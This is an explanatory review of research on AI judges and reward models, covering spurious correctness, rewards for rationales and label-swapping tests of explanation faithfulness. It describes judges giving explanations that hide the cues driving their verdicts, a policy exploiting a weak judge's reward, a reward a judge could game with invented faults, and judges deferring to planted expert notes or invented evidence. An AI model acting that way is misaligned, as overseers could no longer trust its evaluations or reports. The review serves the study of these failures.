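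Five models with accuracy between 74% and 79% on HelpSteer3 had very different rates of spurious correctness: 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 37.9% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Lai and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering give sounder rationales. That holds for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning than without it on all three of their benchmarks.

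RM-R1, the judge that learned from stronger models' rationales before its reinforcement learning, had a rate of 32.9%, well below RRM-32B's. Another version of RM-R1 had a rate of 50.7%. Judges whose final training rewards only the verdict can have very different rates, presumably because their starting models and earlier training differ. Isolating the effect of the reward requires comparing judges trained from the same starting model.

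### What happened when only the verdict earned a reward

Wang and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.251 before training to 0.211 after. The drop was larger, from 0.239 to 0.168, on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators.

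The judge also gave different kinds of reasons after training. DeepSeek-R1 checked every reason for seven flaws, including praise for one answer with no comparison to the other. This flaw appeared in 17.8% of reasons before training and 62.0% after. Reasons that mention only style became more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the answers. Before training, the judge mostly cited specific evidence, such as the place where an error occurs, but afterward it wrote more remarks like "the code has a logical error", which sound professional but don't identify where the problem is.

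Some of the measured decline may come from how the judge phrases its reasons. The instructions for splitting the experts' comments are to keep faults and ignore neutral statements, so the reference lists consist of faults. A judge that starts to describe B's omission as A's merit can lose marks even if it identifies the same difference. In one published case, two answers list the fighting moves of a video-game character, and the experts fault B for leaving out a section called "Unique Abilities". The untrained judge got credit for writing that A includes this section, but the judge trained only on verdicts got none for writing that A includes all the required sections.

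Another case casts doubt on how much of the bad reasoning came from training. A user is converting old Python code with a program and asks how to stop it from adding certain lines. Answer A recommends a command-line option that, according to the experts, does not exist. After verdict-only training, the judge praised A for using the actual option, which Wang and colleagues present as an example of degraded reasoning. But the judge had made the same mistake before training, when the first reason it gave was that A names the correct option.

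Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on a mixture of chat, code and mathematics comparisons, and tested them on three benchmarks. The "unsound" columns give spurious correctness, and all figures are percentages.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 unsound | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 unsound | PPE accuracy | PPE unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 82.7 | 24.6 | 62.2 | 45.2 |
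| 8B, verdict reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 63.7 | 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 89.8 | 21.7 | 63.6 | 34.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| 14B, verdict reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

At 14 billion parameters, rewarding only the verdict raised spurious correctness by seven to nine percentage points on every benchmark. The judge must have given worse reasons for verdicts that it already got right. Newly correct verdicts on harder comparisons, which the judge may argue badly, can explain very little of the rise. On HelpSteer3, accuracy rose by 1.4 points. If every new correct verdict had come with an unsound rationale and nothing else had changed, spurious correctness would have risen from 40.0% to about 41%, but it rose to 46.9%.

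The decline hardly appears at 8 billion parameters, so rewarding only the verdict does not necessarily cause it. Spurious correctness fell by about a point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose enough to raise the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale from 62.4% to 66.1%.

#### Cases where the reasons improved

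Outside text comparisons, judges' reasons have sometimes improved under rewards that scored only the verdict. *SpeechCritic* (2026) describes a judge that compares speech recordings and is supposed to support its verdict with audible evidence tied to particular words. Reinforcement learning on verdicts made the cited evidence more specific and more accurate, though the reward didn't score the rationales. To keep better verdicts from making the rationales look better, the comparison included only cases where the judge gave the same overall verdict with and without this training. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models judge how persuasive an image is. Compared with no training, rewarding only the answer raised the share of rationales grounded in the image by an average of 6.1 percentage points across four models.

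One possible explanation for both these results and the decline in text judges is that rewarding correct verdicts can also select for good reasons, as long as the judge needs those reasons to get the verdict right. A language model that has not yet learned to use sound or images well may need to describe their content before judging it. The Qwen judges were already fairly accurate and cited concrete evidence before training, so their reasons had more room to get worse and less room to improve. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

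#### Why reasons would get worse

Wang and colleagues compared a training run that rewarded only the judge's verdicts with one that also rewarded its reasons. The reward for verdicts rose almost identically in both, but the quality of the reasons in the verdict-only run fell steadily and ended about 24% below that of the other run. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking takes effort and has only a weak effect on the reward, so the judge drops it in favour of easier cues that earn almost as much.

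Reinforcement learning may also favour one-sided praise because it reduces accidental errors. When a judge lists faults in both answers, the verdict stays open until the end, and the judge may then pick the wrong answer. Praising one answer throughout makes the verdict almost certain, so a judge that already has a good idea of the winner would make fewer such errors and earn its reward more reliably.

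A third possibility is that the judges moved their comparing from the list of reasons into a chain of thought. Qwen3 models can write a long one before their answer, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 12,000 tokens per output, far more than a short list needs. If the judges did this, the list was a summary written afterwards, and the training gave them no incentive to keep it informative. Of the three explanations, only the first means that the judge has stopped checking.

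Both studies used reinforcement learning, and neither included a judge trained by outcome filtering. Filtering makes some of what the judge already writes more common, and recipes such as *Self-Taught Evaluators* apply it only a few times, so a new style should be less likely to become dominant. The rise in one-sided praise is therefore weak evidence about judges trained by filtering.

### What happened when the reasons earned a reward too

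Wang and colleagues' combined reward multiplies a score for reasons by the 1 or 0 for the verdict:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome.

A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons, and a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing either. The score for reasons is average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of the list:

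R_rationale = (1/H) · Σ_k P(k) · m(k).

H is the number of expert points. m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge gives five reasons. If the judge's first and third reasons match, its score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, its score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16.

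The formula doesn't penalize unmatched reasons at the end of the list, because a reason that matches nothing only lowers the credit for matches that come after it. A judge can therefore add invented faults to the end of its list without losing any reward, and a longer list gives it more chances of a match.

With this reward, rationale consistency rose from 0.251 to 0.372 on HelpSteer3. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, and 98.7% of reasons cited specific evidence. On creative writing, consistency was 0.253, barely above the untrained judge's 0.239. Most of the benefit there was avoiding a decline, since consistency fell to 0.168 under the ordinary reward.

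The verdicts also improved. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences in content without being misled by style, and JudgeBench contains hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

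These gains have at least two possible explanations besides better reasons producing better verdicts. The combined reward draws on thousands of expert comments that the ordinary reward ignores, and the judge learns from those comments which faults matter. The judge can also learn from more items under the combined reward. As in RM-R1's training, only differences in reward within a group of outputs count, so under the ordinary reward the judge learns nothing from an item on which all eight verdicts are correct. On such an item, the combined reward is still higher for outputs with better reasons.

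#### Rewarding reasons alone

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for giving reasons like the experts'. They report briefly, without figures, that the judge then learned to give verdicts that did not fit its own reasoning. They treat this as a reason to keep both parts of the reward. It is also some of the most direct evidence in either study about how reasons and verdicts are connected. If the verdict simply followed from the written reasons, training that improved the reasons would have changed the verdicts to match. The result shows that a model can learn the two parts of its output separately, but it came from an unusual reward and doesn't show that a normally trained judge does the same.

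#### Lai and colleagues' version

R-Align gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a grading model finds that its rationale matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Compared with the ordinary reward, this reduced spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 by 17.7 points at 14 billion parameters and by 10.0 points at 8 billion. The effect on accuracy was much smaller than Wang and colleagues found, with a gain of 3.9 points at 14 billion parameters on RewardBench 2 and less than one point in each of the other five comparisons. A judge can therefore get much better at naming the decisive fault while choosing the right answer about as often as before.

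#### A later comparison by a third group

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges with the Qwen team's method and several others. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the Qwen team's method scored 65.9% on a small Qwen model, the same as training on verdicts alone. On Google's Gemma3-12B, it scored 66.6%, against 67.4% for verdicts alone. The comparison is uneven because the method needs human reasons, which existed for only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Matching verdict-only training with a fifth of the data could count as a success, but neither result is close to the average gain of about five points that Wang and colleagues reported.

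A second method in the comparison, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), could train on all 60,000 pairs. It rewards a judge for writing critiques that resemble human ones, and trains an extra model to estimate that resemblance for pairs without a human critique. It scored 66.3% and 67.2%, again about level with the ordinary reward. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so they may have tuned these rival methods less carefully than their own. Even so, their results suggest that rewarding reasons does not reliably improve verdicts.

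Li and colleagues' own method did improve them, to 69.2% and 70.3%. It trains a helper model on the 12,000 human critiques to write a checklist for any pair of answers, and rewards the judge for covering the checklist correctly. The checklist also guides a second attempt when all the judge's first attempts fail. When they removed only the reward for reasons, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8% on Gemma3-12B. This result supports the earlier studies, using a different model family and a different grader, GPT-5.5. But it compares judges trained with and without that reward, so it cannot show whether the judge trained without it became worse than it was before training.

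### Effects on the models that judges train

Lai and colleagues use the judge's verdicts to train a policy model. The policy writes an answer, and the judge compares it with a fixed reference answer from another model. The policy gets +1 if the judge prefers its answer and −1 if not. It never receives the judge's reasons, so two judges that gave identical verdicts for completely different reasons would train identical policies.

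In their opening experiment, Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as judges to train copies of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The two judges' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 17 to 26 points higher. Both policies' rewards rose steadily. On outside tests, the policy trained by Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained by RRM-32B collapsed. That policy must have learned to exploit a weakness in RRM-32B's verdicts that the benchmarks didn't reveal.

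Lai and colleagues infer from RRM-32B's reasons that it relies on unreliable heuristics. If they are right, those reasons were unsound but reflected how it judged. The experiment is consistent with this reading, but it compares only two judges, which differ in size and training as well as in their reasons.

The full set of policies gives a broader view. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation. Its average after training depended on the judge:

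| How the judge was trained | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Verdict and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The R-Align judges trained the best policies at both sizes. But in the other two rows, policy quality does not track the quality of the judge's rationales. At 14 billion parameters, the ordinary reward substantially increased the judge's unsound rationales, yet the policy came out slightly better. At 8 billion, the rationales hardly changed, and the policy came out slightly worse. Both policy differences are small enough to be noise, but the rise in unsound rationales at 14 billion did no visible harm to the policy.

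Some scores also fell despite the average gains. The gains came mostly on conversational benchmarks, which other language models usually grade, so a policy may score well by learning to produce responses that AI judges rate highly. Training with the 8B R-Align judge lowered the policy's score from 67.6 to 64.2 on a recent mathematics competition and from 32.0 to 26.9 on a test of instruction following. Training with the ordinary 8B judge lowered the mathematics score more, to 58.3, but the instruction-following score less, to 30.3.

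Lai and colleagues report that a judge's fidelity score predicts the quality of the policy far better than its accuracy does, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Much of this contrast comes from one of the seven judges, RRM-32B, which has ordinary accuracy, very poor fidelity and by far the worst policy. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The correlations are still higher for fidelity, but with six judges the difference could easily be chance.

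Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with a 30-billion-parameter policy on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With the verdict-only judge, the policy scored 19.1% on hard prompts and 62.0% on creative writing. With the judge also rewarded for its reasons, it scored 21.2% and 69.1%. The error ranges overlap for hard prompts but not for creative writing. Wang and colleagues think the gain is clearer on creative writing because those requests contain many small constraints, such as required elements and word limits, and a judge that doesn't check them is easy to fool.

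Li and colleagues did not reproduce that gain when they trained a policy with the Qwen team's method. On the creative-writing part of the same benchmark, their policy scored 18.9 with that method, 19.2 with the ordinary reward, and 21.4 with their own method. However, it was a smaller model trained by a judge with less data.

A judge can also learn to give good reasons by imitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a strong model as a gold standard and trained smaller judges to stand in for it. Policies trained with ordinary judges earned higher and higher rewards from those judges, but their rewards from the gold standard eventually fell. Policies trained with judges that reason first kept scoring well with both. This depended on the judges having learned from the gold standard's reasoning before their reinforcement learning, and judges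 trained by reinforcement learning alone did not match them. None of the judges were rewarded for their reasons, so access to good reasons during training may be what helps, whether through a reward or through imitation.

### How good the references and graders are

A score for agreement with a reference is only as reliable as the reference. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write all of their references. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged human experts' comments and was told to treat their findings as true. RewardBench 2 and PPE have labels but no comments, so they gave Gemini the correct verdict and had it write an explanation.

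Gemini is prompted to support the label in every case. If the answers do not differ in any important way, it should explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justify the label. A judge that wrote about accuracy would then fail for not mentioning the formatting. This may happen often on PPE, because Gemini's own verdicts matched the labels only 62.7% of the time. In the other comparisons, it wrote an authoritative case for a verdict it would not have reached itself.

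Gemini 3 Pro then graded the rationales against these references. Its own rate of spurious correctness was 1.6% on PPE, partly because it was grading its own rationales. GPT-5 and Claude also had low rates with reasoning switched on, so belonging to the same model family as the grader can't fully explain low rates. Lai and colleagues take this agreement among strong models as evidence that good comparisons usually have one main reason, so strict matching rarely marks a valid alternative reason as wrong.

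To check Gemini's grading, people assessed 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales on HelpSteer3. Gemini's decisions agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. That score is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that approved every rationale would score 0.75 if 60% of them were sound, as Gemini's overall grading implies. The check also covered only an untrained judge, and only the benchmark whose references rest on human comments.

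These weaknesses leave the evidence that reasons can get worse firmer than the evidence for how much the new reward improves them. The R-Align judges trained on references that Gemini wrote, so some of their improvement may come from learning what Gemini tends to mention. A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the grading during training, which removes one source of bias but not this one. The judges trained with the ordinary reward saw no references in training, and the decline in their reasons at 14 billion parameters also appears on HelpSteer3, where people supplied the reference reasons.

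Wang and colleagues' references are closer to human judgment throughout. Scores from two grading models, one much stronger than the other, were almost perfectly correlated, and the ranking of judges was similar on the creative-writing set. But we can't tell from the correlation between graders what score a good judge should get. Experts who compare the same two answers often emphasise different faults, and the references merge several experts' comments. A score of 40% would be respectable if a new expert would recover only 60% of the merged list, but poor if the expert would recover 95%.

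### Sound reasons and the causes of the verdict

All these scores measure soundness, and they fit two very different accounts of what drove the 14B judge's verdicts after verdict-only training.

On one account, the judge has stopped checking the answers and now goes by length, tone or formatting, and its vaguer reasons reflect that. Its rationales would then be unsound but fairly faithful, and a reader could take the vagueness as a warning. On the other account, the judge still detects the decisive fault but writes perfunctory reasons that don't reflect it. Its rationales would then be unfaithful, and its verdicts would be better than those rationales suggest. Spurious correctness would rise by the same amount in both cases.

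Verdict-only training never lowered accuracy in Lai and colleagues' six before-and-after comparisons. A judge that had stopped checking should lose accuracy wherever surface features mislead, so this result favours the second account, but only slightly, because surface features often do correlate with quality in benchmarks of this kind. The policy results could have settled more, but they conflict. RRM-32B's reasons and its policy were both bad, whereas the 14B judge's reasons got worse and its policy did not.

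The same doubt applies to judges that are rewarded for their reasons. Wang and colleagues' formula rewards a judge when a correct verdict and reasons that match the experts' list appear in the same output. This is a weaker requirement than the one they describe, that the rationale must "structurally necessitate" the verdict. A judge that picks B for its length but cites A's factual error would get a higher reward than one that admits itChose by length, because "B is longer" will almost never be on the experts' list. Rewarding sound reasons can therefore make this kind of concealment more common.

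Work outside pairwise judging confirms that reasons can become better grounded without having more influence on the decision. In the visual persuasion study, the answer-only reward made rationales better grounded in the image, but the untrained models still scored highest on how sensitive the decision was to the rationale. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures the causal importance of reasoning models' reasoning separately from whether it can be verified, and proposes a reward for each. Neither the Qwen team's judges nor the R-Align judges have been trained with a reward for causal importance. To find out what their verdicts depend on, an experimenter would have to change something the judge sees, such as an answer's length or its author's name, and check whether the verdict changes and the stated reasons mention the change.

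## Experiments that change irrelevant cues and read the judge's explanation

Researchers can run such a test by leaving both answers unchanged and changing only a label, such as a sentence saying when each answer was written. If the verdict changes with the label, a faithful explanation would mention the label.

### Swapping the dates on two answers

*The Silent Judge* applied this design to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset of simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt has one sentence about each text, for example that Response 1 dates from 2025 and Response 2 from 1950. The judge then gets the same pair with the dates swapped. Other labels attribute the texts to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The judge gives the number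 of the text it prefers and then a brief reason. It runs at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly repeatable.

The study's verdict shift rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels are swapped. Its cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label as a reason for the verdict. A high shift rate with a low acknowledgment rate indicates unfaithful explanations.

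In 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when that answer was labelled new and 42 times when it was labelled old. None of the 200 explanations mentioned a date. GPT-4o instead cited qualities of the content, such as clarity and completeness.

Although the study defines the shift rate as a count of changed verdicts, it calculates a difference between two selection rates:

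VSR = P(first chosen | first new, second old) − P(first chosen | first old, second new) = 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30.

This figure is a net count, so any pair on which GPT-4o preferred the answer labelled old cancels one on which it preferred the answer labelled new. GPT-4o must have followed the newer date on at least 30 pairs, and could have done so on as many as 58. On each of these pairs, it preferred A when A was labelled new and B when B was labelled new, and explained both choices by the content. So at least 60 explanations accompanied verdicts that depended on the date, and none of them mentioned it.

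An answer from 1950 to a scientific question could well be out of date, so the date may be a fair reason to prefer the newer answer. That would justify the judge's verdict but not its explanation, which could have given the date as a reason and did not.

The prompt may have encouraged the judge to leave out the date. It tells the judge to consider correctness and clarity and asks briefly why the chosen answer is better, which calls for a justification rather than a list of influences. The judge might have mentioned the date more often if asked what had affected its choice. But ordinary judging prompts are much more like the one in the study.

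The label "expert" had a similar effect. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 62 times when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44 times when the labels were reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's other judge, was less sensitive to dates, with a shift of 16 points on factual answers and 4 on stories. With 100 pairs, a 4-point shift could easily be chance. Neither judge ever acknowledged any of the labels in its explanations.

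### Six judges and six kinds of label

In February 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. In most cases, the judges again never or almost never acknowledged the cues in their explanations. Dates had the largest effect on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, which shifted its choices between stories by 71 points and never mentioned the date.

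The two exceptions were Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations on factual questions. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, about as much as GPT-4o's. Mentioning the date evidently didn't stop them from relying on it, but it could have warned a reader that they did.

How useful that warning is depends on whether a judge mentions the labels that matter and leaves out those that don't. Qwen3-235B's results for four kinds of label suggest that it does neither reliably:

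| Labels swapped | Shift, factual answers | Mentions, factual answers | Shift, stories | Mentions, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Human / language model | 7 points | 2% | 25 points | 0% |
| Old / young author | 17 points | 0% | 20 points | 0% |
| Black / white author | −3 points | 46% | 5 points | 4% |

A positive number means a preference for the first label in the row. On factual answers, the judge mentioned the author's ethnicity almost as often as the date, although ethnicity hardly affected its choices. It never mentioned age, which did affect them. Someone checking these explanations for bias would suspect the judge of favouring one ethnicity and find no sign that it favoured older authors.

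Small shifts can result from opposite effects that cancel out, because the rate is a net figure here too. If a judge preferred the Black author in ten pairs and the white author in ten others, its shift would be zero. The same caution applies to gender labels, which produced shifts between −6 and +4 points and no mentions in the explanations. These results rule out a consistent preference, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

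#### Averaging over all the explanations

The acknowledgment rate is calculated over all explanations, including those for verdicts that would have been the same if the labels were swapped. A faithful judge has less reason to mention the label in those cases. The most important figure is how often the judge mentions the label when it changed the verdict, and this can seldom be worked out from the published averages.

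For Qwen3-235B, a 32-point shift means that the verdict followed the date in at least 32 factual pairs, which account for 64 of the 200 explanations. About 114 of the 200 explanations mentioned the date, but these could include all 64 that needed to mention it or none of them. Gemma's figures allow the same range, so the explanations from these two exceptions could disclose the date's influence in nearly every case where they needed to, or in none.

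Averaging over all explanations doesn't mislead when the rate is zero, since a judge that never mentions the date also fails to mention it where it mattered. A low rate is also informative when the shift is large. On stories, education labels moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, the largest shift in the study, but only 26 of its 200 explanations (13%) mentioned education. At least 148 of the 200 accompanied verdicts that followed the label, so the judge disclosed the deciding label at most 18% of the time.

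Judges mentioned labels in about 10% of explanations on factual questions and 2% on stories, but the average shift was larger on stories (23 points, compared with 18 on factual questions). This is a problem for readers of literary verdicts, who have less to rely on besides the explanation because taste is harder to check than facts.

### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

A label can also affect an explanation without changing the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues looked for this effect in May 2026, using 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of a document. In most of their tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. When two summaries are this close in quality, a label can more easily decide the verdict.

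Five small open models judged the summaries under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels saying that a language model wrote summary 1 and that an older method, which extracts sentences from the document, wrote summary 2. For the paraphrases these labels were true in name only.
- Flip: the same labels the other way round.
- Placebo: official-looking badges that carry no information.
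- Reveal-After: the flipped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

To measure changes in the explanation, Tapwal and colleagues took the comparisons on which the verdict was the same with and without labels. They converted both explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated a distance from the cosine of the angle between them:

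δ = (1 − cos) / 2.

Identical explanations have a distance of 0. The reported averages for the five judges ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, and Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations even when their verdicts had not changed. These averages are oddly high. A distance of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine of −0.5, whereas unrelated texts usually have a cosine near zero or above, which would give a distance of 0.5 or less. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be far more alike than that. The study also defines the share of explanations that change by more than a set threshold, and the reported figures would make more sense as that share.

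Any change to a prompt will probably also cause some rewording in the judge's explanation. To show that the labels' meaning caused the rewording, the experiment would need to compare it with the effect of a meaningless change, such as a different typeface marker or an extra blank line.

A second measure is the share of explanations whose wording is closer to a description of the label-favoured summary than to a description of the other one. This share was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, between 0.25 and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.10 or less for the other three judges. All of these are below one half, so they are weak evidence that the judges adapted their reasons to the label. The evidence would be stronger if the shares rose when the labels appeared.

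The tests that altered the style of a summary are easier to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of the two summaries with redundant text and counted the explanations whose wording matched the change, for instance by crediting the padded summary with "detail", which presents its extra length as a merit. Depending on the judge, between 30% and 55% of explanations matched.

#### Locking the evidence before scoring

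Tapwal and colleagues also tested two ways of making judges less susceptible. The simpler one, which asks the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, made them more susceptible. With a padded summary, the share of explanations that matched the padding rose to between 48% and 70%. This may be partly because the required output still puts the verdict before the explanation, so the criteria gave the judge more ways to justify a choice without making it write an evaluation first.

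The other method, called Proof-Before-Preference, does control the order:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four criteria, with quotations to support them, and gives no verdict.
2. The procedure locks the notes, so the judge cannot revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The scores are added up to give a verdict, and the judge writes a justification that refers to the notes.

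With this method, the share of explanations that matched the padding fell to between 15% and 26%. In the Reveal-After condition, judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with the standard prompt and 5% to 22% of the time with locked notes. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's verdicts in the other conditions. Each cell gives the number of wins for summary 1, wins for summary 2, and ties.

| Labels | Standard prompt | Locked notes |
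|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 / 0 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| Truth | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flip | 800 / 200 / 0 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

The standard prompt allowed ties, but the judge never declared one. Labels had a huge effect on its choices. Summary 1 gained votes both when it was labelled as a language model's work and when the labels were flipped, so something about the presence of labels mattered besides what they said. If the judge had simply preferred the summary labelled as a language model's work, flipping the labels should have moved votes to summary 2.

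With locked notes, the judge declared a tie more than 92% of the time. The human checkers mostly did the same, so its verdicts became more accurate. But so many ties also make it hard to assess the method's resistance to labels, because few verdicts are left to shift. A more demanding test would be whether a label could reverse the verdict on pairs with a real but modest difference in quality.

Locking prevents the judge from adjusting its evidence to suit a finished verdict. But the judge can still collect evidence that suits the label, because the published prompt lets it see the labels while it writes its notes.

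### Judges that reason or investigate before the verdict

In both label-swapping studies, the judge had to give its verdict before its reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. The results show that judges are poor at reporting afterward what caused their verdicts. The studies did not test whether a judge that writes its reasons first, as judges trained by outcome filtering do, would visibly use the label in its reasoning.

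Reasoning before giving a verdict does seem to improve the verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the same judges with and without a thinking mode and found that thinking made them more robust to every bias tested, including position, length and majority opinion.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it answers mentions the cue in its reasoning. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It and two other judges labeled responses to risky requests as safe or unsafe. The researchers kept the responses the same and added a short notice about the consequences of the verdicts. One version warned that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another threatened permanent removal, and a third promised that high-scoring models would reach millions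 of users.

All three notices made the judges slightly more lenient, by about 3 percentage points on average over two safety benchmarks. The largest shift on those benchmarks was in the reasoning judge, which called 33.1% of one set of borderline responses unsafe without a notice and 23.3% with the notice about wide deployment. On the corresponding set from the other benchmark, the same notice made that judge 2.4 points stricter, so the size of the largest shift is probably partly due to chance.

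Gupta and colleagues then searched the judge's reasoning for references to the consequences, and report none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this bias. The search counted any match on a list of words and phrases that includes "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down". Even if the judge had not noticed the stated consequences, its reasoning about whether a response is harmful should occasionally contain "consequence", and its reasoning about drugs or weapons should contain "production". A count of zero therefore suggests that the search may not have worked properly, or that it did not cover the full reasoning. The judge's detailed results also include only about ten responses per group from one benchmark that should have supplied 80.

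#### Judges that use tools

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence on judges that work before deciding. Its judges assess AI agents that have carried out tasks such as repairing software, reorganising files or answering questions from the web. The judge can read everything the agent did and has tools for checking the result. Automatic tests separately establish whether the agent succeeded.

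The cue is a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert has reviewed the work and confidently found that it failed or succeeded. Each judge assessed each case three times without the note and three times with it, and the majority verdict counted. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict. Pooled over five datasets, it overturned 11% of correct verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Qwen3-235B, 28% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had been the most accurate of the four without the note. A much weaker note, from someone who had "only skimmed" the work, overturned 8% of correct verdicts, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

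An expert's opinion is better evidence than a date, and a judge that gives it some weight is not being irrational. When the judges had originally been wrong, the note often corrected them, and in about a third of those cases it did so by prompting a useful check that the judge had skipped before. The trouble was that the judges gave way even when they had decisive evidence of their own. Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three kinds:

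- Over-trust: the judge investigates much as before and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to agree with the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invents evidence, or a requirement that the task never contained.
- Under-investigation: the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes in Sonnet's verdicts and 75% in Opus's, while the other two judges had a more even mix of types. Three language models classified the changes by majority vote. Three people who independently labelled 97 of the changes also found over-trust most common, at 73%, but they found far fewer hallucinations than the models did (9 versus 26).

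The individual cases show more about whether explanations are faithful than these totals do. In one, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the records and passed the work. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent anyway, saying it was deferring to the expert. The verdict was wrong, but the explanation appears faithful, and anyone who read it would know to discount the judge's deference to the expert.

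In a contrasting case, an agent had to name five East Asian string instruments on display at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one of them a "huqin", while the museum's title is "erhu", a particular instrument in the huqin family. Brown and colleagues reproduce one run without the note, in which the judge called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the work. With the note, the judge found the same facts but called the name factually incorrect and failed the agent for it. Its explanation does not mention the expert. The judge had also failed the agent in one of the three runs without the note, which weakens the example, but the same thing happened in a case about film credits where the judge had passed the agent in all three.

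In a third case, which falls in between, an agent had to write three distinct, non-empty text-editor macros (stored sequences of keystrokes). In its working notes, the judge guessed that the expert had objected to two of them as trivial, and noted that the work met every stated criterion. In its final explanation, the judge criticised the work for missing the "spirit" of the requirement, and the score fell from 100 to 88. The notes clearly show the expert's influence, but in the final explanation the judge presented the objection as its own.

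Brown and colleagues count both open deference and silent reweighing of evidence as over-trust. Their figures therefore don't show how often a judge admitted that the note had changed its mind, which is what an acknowledgment rate would measure. But the study does show that when judges reason before deciding, they sometimes say explicitly that a cue influenced them, so the acknowledgment rates of zero in the label-swapping studies don't apply to these judges.

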